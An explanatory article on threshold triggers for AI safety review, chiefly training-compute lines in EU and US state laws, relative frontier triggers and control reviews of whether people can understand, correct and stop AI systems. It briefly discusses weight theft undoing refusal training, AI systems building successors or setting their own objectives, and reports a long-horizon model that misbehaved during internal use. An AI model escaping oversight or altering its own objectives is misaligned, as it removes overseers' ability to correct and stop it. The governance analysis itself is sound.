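# Threshold triggers for AI safety review: training compute, AI-built successors, self-set objectives and critical deployment

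## What a trigger is and what a control review examines

A threshold trigger for AI safety review is a condition, set in advance, that when met requires someone to examine an AI system. The reviewer may be the company that builds the system, an organisation that uses it, or a government. The threshold is the value or description at which the condition is met. Governments and AI companies have been writing such conditions since about 2023, mostly for the largest and most capable models.

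In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, postponed training its next model. Its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted the time mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what people intend. It had decided that the next generation of models called for a higher standard than it had at the time, and was not responding to an accident. Amodei's account mentions no rule that required the delay, and a less patient company could have gone ahead. He also writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a real sacrifice. What should oblige a company in that position to stop and have its plan examined, whatever its leaders think at the time?

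OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* names levels of dangerous ability in advance. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for concern: a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold for longer, according to 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a Chinese business news report. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown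 security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

So a written condition had changed what the company had to do in practice. But OpenAI also wrote the condition, ran the tests and judged the result. 刘 reports that critics asked what evidence outsiders could ever see that the safety work was complete.

### Models, training and agents

The models in these cases consist of a huge quantity of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a structure called the architecture. Training sets the weights. A computer repeatedly feeds the model data, measures its errors and adjusts the weights slightly. Developers usually begin with pre-training on very large and varied data, which gives the model its general knowledge. They then refine the model, for instance by fine-tuning it on narrower data or by reinforcement learning. Deployment is the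 stage at which people use the finished model.

Anyone who copies the file containing a model's weights has the model. A thief could also undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, which is why people so often discuss weight security alongside alignment.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares it to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's operations per second to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, about ten thousand such chips would need a year to perform 10^26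 FLOP, a figure that recurs in American rules.

Heim and Koessler also distinguish the model, which is the weights and source code, from the system, which is everything around it, such as the interface and the connections to other software. An AI agent is a system that runs a model in a loop. The model receives a goal, chooses an action such as running a program or opening a web page, reads the result and chooses the next action, often without anyone approving the steps. The same weights can therefore run in a chat window or in an agent with access to a company's servers.

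### What a control review examines

A control review is a formal examination of whether people can still understand, correct and stop an AI system, before its training or use goes further. Understanding means being able to find out what the system is doing and why. Correcting means being able to change its behaviour and confirm that the change worked. Stopping means being able to shut down every running copy, including any that an agent might have started or an intruder might have taken. Amodei similarly links the danger of losing control to how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. Triggers are one way developers can be required to do so.

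Here, "control review" means a family of procedures, most of which already exist under other names. The most familiar is the model evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a range of such tests, from ideal to practical, for a model that could advise a novice on building a biological or chemical weapon. The ideal test would compare untrained people using the model with a group that lacked it, but nobody can do this with real weapons. Researchers can substitute a harmless laboratory task, or have a human expert play the part of a future model to learn which steps are hardest. As of 2024, they most often asked the model difficult questions. A model that fails this easier test is probably far from the dangerous ability, though it might have passed with better prompting or more tools. A model that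 passes may have memorised similar questions.

Even a perfect test of a model's ability doesn't show whether people can control it, since a mediocre model may be harder to switch off or trace than a very capable one. A risk assessment therefore draws on more than ability tests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists evaluations as one source, along with outside research, expert consultation, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents.

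The safety case comes closest to a full control review. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett, Koessler and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a report that argues step by step, with evidence, why a system is safe enough in the particular conditions where it will run, and notes its use in aviation and nuclear power. It shifts the burden of proof, because an evaluation can end with testers finding no problem, whereas a safety case needs a positive argument that the system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It also treats the full safety case as an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. A rule that requires a control review today may therefore produce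 good tests but an incomplete argument that the system is safe.

### The four pieces of a trigger

Heim and Koessler break a rule for AI models into five questions: which risks it should counter, which models could pose them, which metric identifies those models, what threshold to set for that metric, and what requirements to attach. In a control review, the risk is already settled and the metric determines which models the rule covers, so the metric, the threshold and the requirements remain to be chosen. The rule should also specify when to check the metric, because the same metric can be useful or useless depending on when it is checked.

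The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms that Heim and Koessler cite, contains a simple example of a trigger. The measure is a platform's average number of monthly users in the EU, the line is 45 million, and the consequence is a duty to assess systemic risks. The line makes clear which platforms have this duty, without implying that a platform becomes dangerous at exactly 45 million users. Lines can also be descriptions. European data protection law requires an impact assessment when an organisation processes data "on a large scale", and leaves it to member states to say how large that is. OpenAI's Critical level is also a description, so somebody has to judge whether a model fits it.

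A trigger can apply before training, after training, when the company's own staff start using the model, or when it is released to customers. Before training there is no model to test, but companies know roughly how much compute a large run will use because they have to budget for it, and a rule can require strong security before the weights exist. After training, evaluators can measure the model's abilities directly, though by then the weights could be stolen. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate protections. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the company policies it covered typically schedule evaluations during training, before deployment and after it.

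Such a schedule can easily overlook internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported on a model that the company had trained for long tasks and given to some of its staff. The model failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught, and OpenAI suspended access. A trigger tied to public release would not yet have prompted a review.

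That is a missed case, in which a trigger fails to fire on a system that turns out to be dangerous, or at least badly behaved. A false alarm is the opposite error, in which a trigger fires on a harmless system. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Suppose a regulator watches a hundred new models, two of them dangerous. A low threshold that flags twenty models, including both dangerous ones, produces eighteen false alarms. A higher threshold that flags five models, only one of them dangerous, produces four false alarms but leaves a dangerous model unexamined.

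Which line is better depends on the consequence of crossing it. Eighteen unnecessary halts would be far more disruptive than eighteen unnecessary notices to a regulator. Heim and Koessler's general rule is that a crude measure should trigger light and provisional duties, while a measure closer to the actual risk can justify burdensome and final ones. This seems right, and it means that nobody can judge a threshold number without knowing what crossing it triggers.

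### If-then commitments, and some neighbours of the trigger

Much of the thinking about company triggers comes from the if-then commitment. The Carnegie Endowment describes it as a promise that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain protections ready, and must delay deployment or development until they are. The capability in the "if" part is called a tripwire. Because tests are imprecise, a developer can leave a buffer and act when a model comes near the tripwire. The appeal is partly political, because people who expect dangerous capabilities soon and people who expect them never can sign the same commitment. The second group expects it to require little more than some testing.

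The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines conditions that people might have written in 2020, such as AI showing deceptive or misaligned behaviour, and argues that models have since met or nearly met them while development continued. This is weak evidence against written commitments, because nobody had written these ones. It does suggest that people get used to each new ability, which is a reason to set triggers early and make them hard to change.

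A trigger for a control review is a rule that requires an examination when a specified condition is met. The examination may end in permission to proceed. If an activity is prohibited, or crosses a "red line", no review can permit it. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans certain practices outright.

Risk limits are more easily confused with triggers, because both are called "thresholds". In *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, signed in 2024, AI companies promise to keep risks within thresholds they have defined and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot. These thresholds are limits that a developer must not exceed, and a trigger should require a review well before the developer reaches one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and these would also need triggers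 below them to be of any use.

Incident reports come only after something has gone wrong. The AI Act obliges providers of the largest models to report serious incidents, and such a report may well prompt a review, as the Hugging Face incident did at OpenAI.

### Five tests for a trigger

Heim and Koessler list six features that make compute convenient for regulators, among them that it tracks risk, that developers can estimate it beforehand and that outsiders can verify it. With some merging, and one addition about time, their list yields five questions to put to any trigger:

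- Does it track danger?
- Can someone check it in advance?
- Is it hard to evade?
- Does it leave time to act?
- Does it spare harmless systems?

A condition that a data-centre operator or an inspector can check in advance is more useful than one that only the developer can verify. Heim and Koessler note that a developer may be able to lower its model's score on a particular benchmark while the model stays about as capable. Reducing training compute, with the same methods, generally makes the model worse, so a compute trigger is harder to evade. A trigger should also fire early enough to leave time to build safeguards before the danger arrives. It should avoid catching harmless systems, both to be fair to small companies and universities and because reviewers who see mostly false alarms will stop reading carefully.

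No measure is likely to do well on all five, because measures that are easy to check early tend to be only loosely connected to danger, while more closely connected ones, such as tested ability, usually can't be checked until the model exists.

### Four kinds of candidate

Company rules such as OpenAI's are mostly based on what a model is able to do. The candidates for a control trigger are based on other facts, which people can often establish without first testing the model's capabilities. These candidates fall into four kinds according to what they measure.

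Input triggers measure what goes into a model. Training compute is the main one, and the Institute for Law & AI article calls a compute threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Process triggers concern how a system is built, above all whether AI systems built it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that if systems can fully build their own successors, the ways people secure, monitor and shape them matter much more. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should set off closer monitoring or a pause.

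Permission triggers concern what a system may do without asking. The most consequential permission is probably the authority to change its own objectives, meaning the goals or rewards people use to judge its behaviour. An operator must decide to grant that authority, so in principle the operator can pause for a review first.

Setting triggers are based on where a system is used and what depends on it, as in a power grid or a military command. They can catch systems that the other measures miss. For example, a small, old model that recommends when to open a dam's gates would meet a setting trigger, even though it used too little training compute to meet a compute trigger.

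## Training compute and the fixed lines in law

Most laws that single out the largest AI models do so by training compute, and legislators have so far set the threshold at either 10^25 or 10^26 operations. The higher threshold is ten times the lower one, and many models fall between them.

### Estimating a model's compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For most such models a simple formula gives a good estimate:

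training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The computer then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, such as relating distant parts of a long text to each other.

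Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published both numbers. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost four times the European Union's line of 10^25, and a bit more than a third of the 10^26 in American state laws. With the same design, Meta would have crossed the European line after about 4 trillion tokens and the American one after about 41 trillion. A developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens before training starts, so it knows early on which side of a line the model will fall. (Llama 3.1 is an old model by now, and the leading models of 2026 have used far more compute.)

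Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 32 billion of them for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. This is below both lines, although the model has more total parameters than Llama 3.1.

An analyst can also estimate compute without knowing anything about the model, by multiplying the number of chips, the length of the run, the rated speed of each chip, and the fraction of that speed the chips reach. Ten thousand of the A100 chips described earlier, running at 40% of their rated speed, would need about fifty weeks to perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The company that owns the data centre can do this calculation from its own records, which is why Heim and Koessler think outsiders can verify compute without learning a developer's secrets.

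It is less clear which operations to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. When they wrote in 2024, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. Developers and their customers also fine-tune the same model many times, so someone would have to keep updating the total. But a recital of the EU's AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The California law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same wording.

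In 2024 the choice of definition hardly mattered. The compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year, so an extra 14% amounted to about five weeks of growth. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, so the broader definition now looks better, but it is also harder to apply. During reinforcement learning a model generates a huge number of attempts at a task, and developers may discard many of them without adjusting any weights. A regulator will have to decide whether generating the discarded attempts was part of training.

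### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler's argument depends mainly on four claims, which are not equally strong: training compute correlates with a model's ability, developers can measure it before training, a compute threshold is hard to evade, and the threshold exempts small developers.

The evidence for the correlation comes from scaling laws, which are regularities found across many training runs. As compute increases, a model's loss, meaning its error at predicting data, falls predictably, and models with lower loss tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they pursue unintended goals, and people rely on them more heavily, so their failures do more harm. Each step in this chain is weaker than the one before it. Heim and Koessler accept this, and call compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy"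 for large-scale harm. Selecting models by compute will include some harmless ones and miss some dangerous ones, but for their purpose it is enough that the models trained with the most compute include most of the dangerous ones.

The best reason to use compute is probably that it can be measured early. Capabilities cannot be tested until the model exists, and the number of users, another measure that Heim and Koessler consider, cannot be counted until the model is released.

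Compute thresholds are hard to evade only while training methods stay the same. Heim and Koessler describe better algorithms as gradual progress rather than circumvention. That's fair to developers, but a model that needs less compute still falls below a fixed threshold.

The claim about small developers is true at any given moment, because only rich companies can buy the most compute. It also weakens fastest over time, because chips get cheaper and methods improve, which gradually brings a fixed line within reach of smaller companies. Heim and Koessler acknowledge this and give it as one reason a regulator might have to raise the line.

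They conclude that a compute line should work as an "initial filter" to make sure that regulators know about potentially dangerous models and that companies put enough effort into understanding the risks. Any precautions attached to the line should be provisional, as their general rule about crude measures requires. On this view, crossing the line is a reason to examine a model but gives little evidence of whether it is dangerous, and falling below the line doesn't show that a model is safe.

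Treating the threshold as a filter also answers part of Hooker's 2024 objection to compute thresholds. Hooker doubts that compute is a good proxy for risk and expects fixed thresholds to go out of date quickly. A poor proxy is acceptable in a filter, because its mistakes lead only to some unnecessary scrutiny. Going out of date is a more serious problem, because a threshold that once picked out a few exceptional models may later do little to distinguish between models.

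### The lines legislators have drawn

The laws agree on the measure, but differ on the number and on what happens above it.

| Rule | Line | Main duties above the line | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Duties apply since August 2025 |
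| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report at release and report critical incidents; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Close to California's | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Close to California's, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | In force from 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
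| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Tell the government about training, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 |

Article 51 of the European law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "systemic risk", meaning risk of harm on the scale of a whole society or market. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. With the notice, the developer may argue that its model is an exception that doesn't pose such risks, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the member states may block. This fits Heim and Koessler's idea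 of a filter fairly well, because the threshold is used to identify which developers must come forward, and officials can then exempt models it wrongly includes and add models it misses.

The American figure of 10^26 comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked on his first day in office. The order set a separate reporting threshold for computing clusters, based on how many operations a cluster can perform per second. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, combined the 10^26 figure with a training cost of more than $100 million. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of the bill said a threshold that officials could not update would eventually cover routine models while missing small, efficient ones with dangerous abilities.

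SB 53, which California enacted a year later, kept the number but imposed lighter duties. New York and Illinois followed, and New York's act took longest to settle. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed it in December 2025 and signed a negotiated amendment in March 2026. The New York State Senate's original text defined a frontier model by both 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment also adopted California's test for a large developer, which is annual revenue above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws use "the same core regulatory template" and describes the Illinois audit as the most notable addition.

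In *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), a comparison of the three laws, John Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and colleagues similarly describe SB 53 in *Trust but Verify* (2026) as a way to generate evidence for later policy. A rough compute threshold suits that purpose because a report about a harmless model does little damage.

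Developers know their compute early, but the state laws make limited use of this. In California, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations, but its transparency report is due only when it makes the model available to others. Large developers must also assess the risks of using their models internally and send the state summaries, by default every three months. SB 53 doesn't require a company to tell the state that it is about to begin a large training run. The revoked federal order did require that, and the European notice can also come before training ends. Those two rules are better templates for a control review that takes place before training goes further.

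The states have also been slower to provide for change. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider whether developers can know before training that they are covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria are close to Heim and Koessler's reasons for using compute, so the department may well recommend keeping compute and changing only the number. Only the legislature can amend the definition. Illinois expects its first report with recommended updates by January 2029.

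### How many models the lines catch

When the EU's negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, few models had reached it. The largest model of that year, Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that developers had publicly released about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP and 2 above 10^26 by April 2025.

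Kumar and Manning then forecast the numbers for the end of 2028:

| Line | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | End of 2028, 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

If the counts grew by a steady percentage from April 2025 to these medians, roughly 60 models would be above the lower line and 10 above the higher one at the end of 2026. These figures are rough interpolations.

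The forecast starts from the total amount of compute that the world will use for AI. Kumar and Manning averaged two estimates of its growth, 3.4 times a year and 6.3 times a year, giving the lower one three times as much weight. The result was about 4.1 times a year. They assumed that 40% of this compute would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to research experiments and to running finished models. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions they had found for 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of Gemini Ultra's size.

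The number of models as large as the year's largest depends on what share of the year's training compute that model uses. If it uses half, there is room for at most one other model of that size. If it uses 5%, there is room for twenty in total. Kumar and Manning let the share vary between 5% and 50%, which is one reason their ranges are so wide.

These numbers don't measure how many models regulators will have to deal with. Kumar and Manning count every release, including Chinese models that developers may not offer in Europe or the United States, and image and video generators that may not count as general-purpose AI. But their database includes only notable models, which probably makes the medians too low. The forecast also leaves out companies that modify someone else's model, which could have duties of their own. It dates from early 2025, so it doesn't account for any later changes in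 how developers train models.

Still, each year brings more new models above a fixed line than the year before. If the medians are about right, the number of models that count as "frontier" under the American line will rise from 2 to 81 in under four years. The lower line caught about fifteen times as many models as the higher one in April 2025, but by the end of 2028 it would catch only about twice as many.

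### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

Anthropic has argued for both numbers at different times. When it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it called 10^26 an "acceptable starting point" and warned that this threshold might miss some powerful models. In June 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed federal rules for models above 10^25 FLOP if the developer also earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Developers would have to test these models, publish the results and submit to independent evaluation, and the government could block a dangerous release.

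In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson confirming that the draft represents the June proposals. David Sacks, an investor who had advised the Trump administration on AI, objected publicly the next day. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

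Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that a low threshold would protect established companies from competition, because large laboratories can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. EconoTimes puts the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. That is plausible, since fourfold yearly growth from Gemini Ultra would give about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026.

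Sacks is right that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier. It was a fifth of the largest model's compute in 2023 and is now a hundredth or less. But 10^26 is already a tenth or less of the leading models' compute, and with fourfold growth a year, the frontier moves up by another factor of ten in about twenty months. Raising the line from 10^25 to 10^26 would therefore give a regulator less than two years before the new line was as far behind the frontier as 10^25 is now.

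The worry about startups is harder to assess. If the bill keeps the financial conditions from June, a small company would stay outside the rules no matter how much compute it used. But Sacks wrote "eventually", and a fixed dollar threshold can go out of date just as a fixed compute threshold can. A successful startup might pass $500 million in AI revenue while its models were still well behind the best.

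The lower line makes more sense if the aim is to find dangerous models and not just the newest ones. If a model trained with 10^27 FLOP can help someone attack a power grid, later models will be able to do the same with less compute as methods improve, and they will be no less dangerous because better models exist. Heim and Koessler give this as a reason to lower a threshold over time. They also give reasons to raise it, such as evidence that models of a certain size are fairly harmless, or that the rules have begun to burden many small developers. Part of the disagreement is therefore about the line's purpose. Watching for abilities that no model has had before requires a line near the top, while catching every model with a known dangerous ability requires one that stays put or falls.

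The burden of a low line also depends on the duties it triggers. Asking the developers of 165 models to send a notice or publish a report seems manageable. Independently evaluating every model would be a much larger burden, so Sacks's objection has more force against the June proposal than it would have against SB 53. It would be reasonable to require notification at 10^25 and keep the heavier duties for a higher line, at least until evaluators have learned more about the models in between.

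The bill may still change. On 20 October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic would rewrite part of it under pressure from safety advocates, who thought the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) rejects a permanent number and argues that the legal definition should move with the frontier. It warns that a broad definition burdens fairly benign models.

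## Orders of magnitude above the frontier

A fixed line falls further behind the largest models every year. A relative trigger avoids this by measuring each planned training run against the largest one so far. In its simplest form, a control review is due when

planned training compute > k × frontier baseline

The frontier baseline is the training compute of the largest model trained so far, and whoever writes the rule chooses the multiple k. With a baseline of 10^27 FLOP and k = 10, a developer could start a run of 9 × 10^27 FLOP without a review, but a run of 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP would need one.

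A different kind of relative rule covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest, so it applies whenever a leading developer trains a model of the usual size. A trigger set orders of magnitude above the frontier is meant for leaps to a scale that nobody has tried, so it should apply rarely.

The highest training compute estimate for any model in December 2026 was about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Our World in Data. A tenfold trigger would be 9.4 × 10^27 FLOP. The downward-looking rule would start at 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, almost the same as the American threshold of 10^26, though the two will probably be far apart in two or three years.

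### Why a relative count stays steady

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models the downward-looking rule and the fixed lines would cover. They suggest that a regulator could apply the downward-looking rule in three-month periods, covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest model at the start of the period, and any model larger than that. The table shows their median forecasts of new models per year. The last row shows the yearly increase in their median count for the fixed line.

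| New models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within about 3 times of the largest | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Within 10 times | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |
| Within about 32 times | 20 | 22 | 24 | 23 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 | 17 | 23 | 34 |

The relative counts barely change because total compute cancels out. In the data from 2017 to 2023, each tenfold step up in model size received roughly ten times as much of the year's training compute. If that pattern holds, the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest is about 2.3 divided by the largest model's share of the year's training compute. A share of 16%, near the middle of the range that Kumar and Manning assume, gives about 15 models. If the world trains with four times as much compute next year, the largest model and those near it all grow, and the count is still about 15.

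A share of 50% would give about 5 models and a share of 5% would give 46, which is why the 90% ranges for the tenfold rule run from 6 to 35. The actual numbers from 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11, so "steady" means without a trend. An agency could still plan its staffing around these numbers, which it can't do with a fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning add that the better rule depends on whether a model's risk comes from its absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier.

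### How often a tenfold trigger fires

If frontier compute grows by a factor of g each year, it takes ln k / ln g years to grow by a factor of k. At fourfold annual growth, frontier compute would reach a trigger set at ten times its current level in 2.30 / 1.39, or about 1.7, years.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. But the record has risen much more slowly of late. In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) noted that the largest known model was xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and GPT-6 Astra, released a year later, used only 1.9 times as much.

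| Multiple | Growth of 1.9 times a year | 4 times a year | 5 times a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.7 years | 0.8 years | 0.7 years |
| 10 | 3.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |
| 100 | 7.2 years | 3.3 years | 2.9 years |

One slow year may not mean much, especially since Our World in Data notes that about half of the notable models in Epoch's database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no compute figure. But growth could also slow because training runs are nearing a length limit. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the increase in compute since 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to reach their economic limit of about nine months around 2027. Run length has been growing about 1.4-fold a year. If it stopped growing, a fivefold annual increase in compute would fall to about 3.6-fold, and the time needed for a tenfold increase would lengthen to 1.8 years, unless developers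 made up the difference with more chips.

These intervals assume that the baseline stays fixed between reviews, but under the simple definition it rises with each new record. If the largest model grows fourfold every year, each record is only four times the previous one, so a tenfold trigger never fires. To get a review every 1.7 years, the rule has to measure from the largest run that has already passed a control review, which I will call the reviewed baseline.

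### The argument from untested scale

A model's loss, its error in predicting text, can be predicted across increases in compute much larger than tenfold. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes forecasting the model's loss, and its pass rate on some programming problems, from runs with no more than a thousandth of its compute. So it is only partly true that people can predict a model's abilities only near scales they have already tried, which is the usual reason for reviewing a run ten times larger.

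The same report found some other abilities hard to predict. In 2022 Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a task has twenty steps and a model must get every one right. At 80% reliability per step it succeeds about 1% of the time, at 95% about 36%, and at 99% about 82%. Smooth improvement in the underlying skill therefore produces a sudden jump in the score. This should reassure a reviewer only a little, because a cyberattack also needs most of its steps to work.

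The most recent evidence is in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026) published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of code. The loss is measured as log-perplexity, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token, as *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains. A value of 0.69 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about one half.

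Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at values of about 0.68 to 0.70. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as writing that he doesn't know what those capabilities will be, and that developers may not be testing for them today. So even with OpenAI's internal data, he can forecast the loss better than what a model with that loss will do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the chart.

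But the same chart gives little support to the idea that surprises come from jumps in compute. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Yet the compute used in the largest known training run did not double over the year to September 2026. (The test set is small, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the acceleration is a measurement artefact, though he doubts it.) Large runs can also produce disappointing models. An Epoch AI analyst told the news site Transformer that OpenAI apparently considered GPT-4.5, a very large model for its time, worse at coding than a smaller Claude model.

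GPT-6 Astra is the hardest case for the argument. OpenAI judged it Critical in cybersecurity, though it used less than twice the compute of Grok 4. A review trigger set at ten times Grok 4's compute, or even at twice, would not have applied to it.

A better argument for reviewing jumps is that a developer that goes straight to ten times the compute has no finished models in between to study. If it doubled its compute several times instead, it could study each model before building the next, and might notice a new ability while it was still weak. Pausing at set points during the run to test the partly trained model can provide some of the same information, so a review of a planned jump should probably require such pauses.

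### Four hard cases

A developer that increases training compute ninefold twice ends up with a model that uses 81 times the original compute. If the frontier baseline rises with each new model, neither step exceeds the tenfold threshold. But if the baseline rises only after a model has been reviewed, the second step triggers a review because it is still measured from the original model. The first step goes unreviewed under either rule, since it is below the threshold. The rule should also count steps by different companies together, because otherwise two developers could reach the same total increase by taking turns.

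Secrecy makes training compute harder to estimate. Epoch AI gives 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4 but calls the figure speculative, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Even careful outsiders' estimates can be far off. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed to Anthropic's disclosure in December that most of its 2026 models had used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes such estimates, replied that he had guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 series, and revised several of his assumptions.

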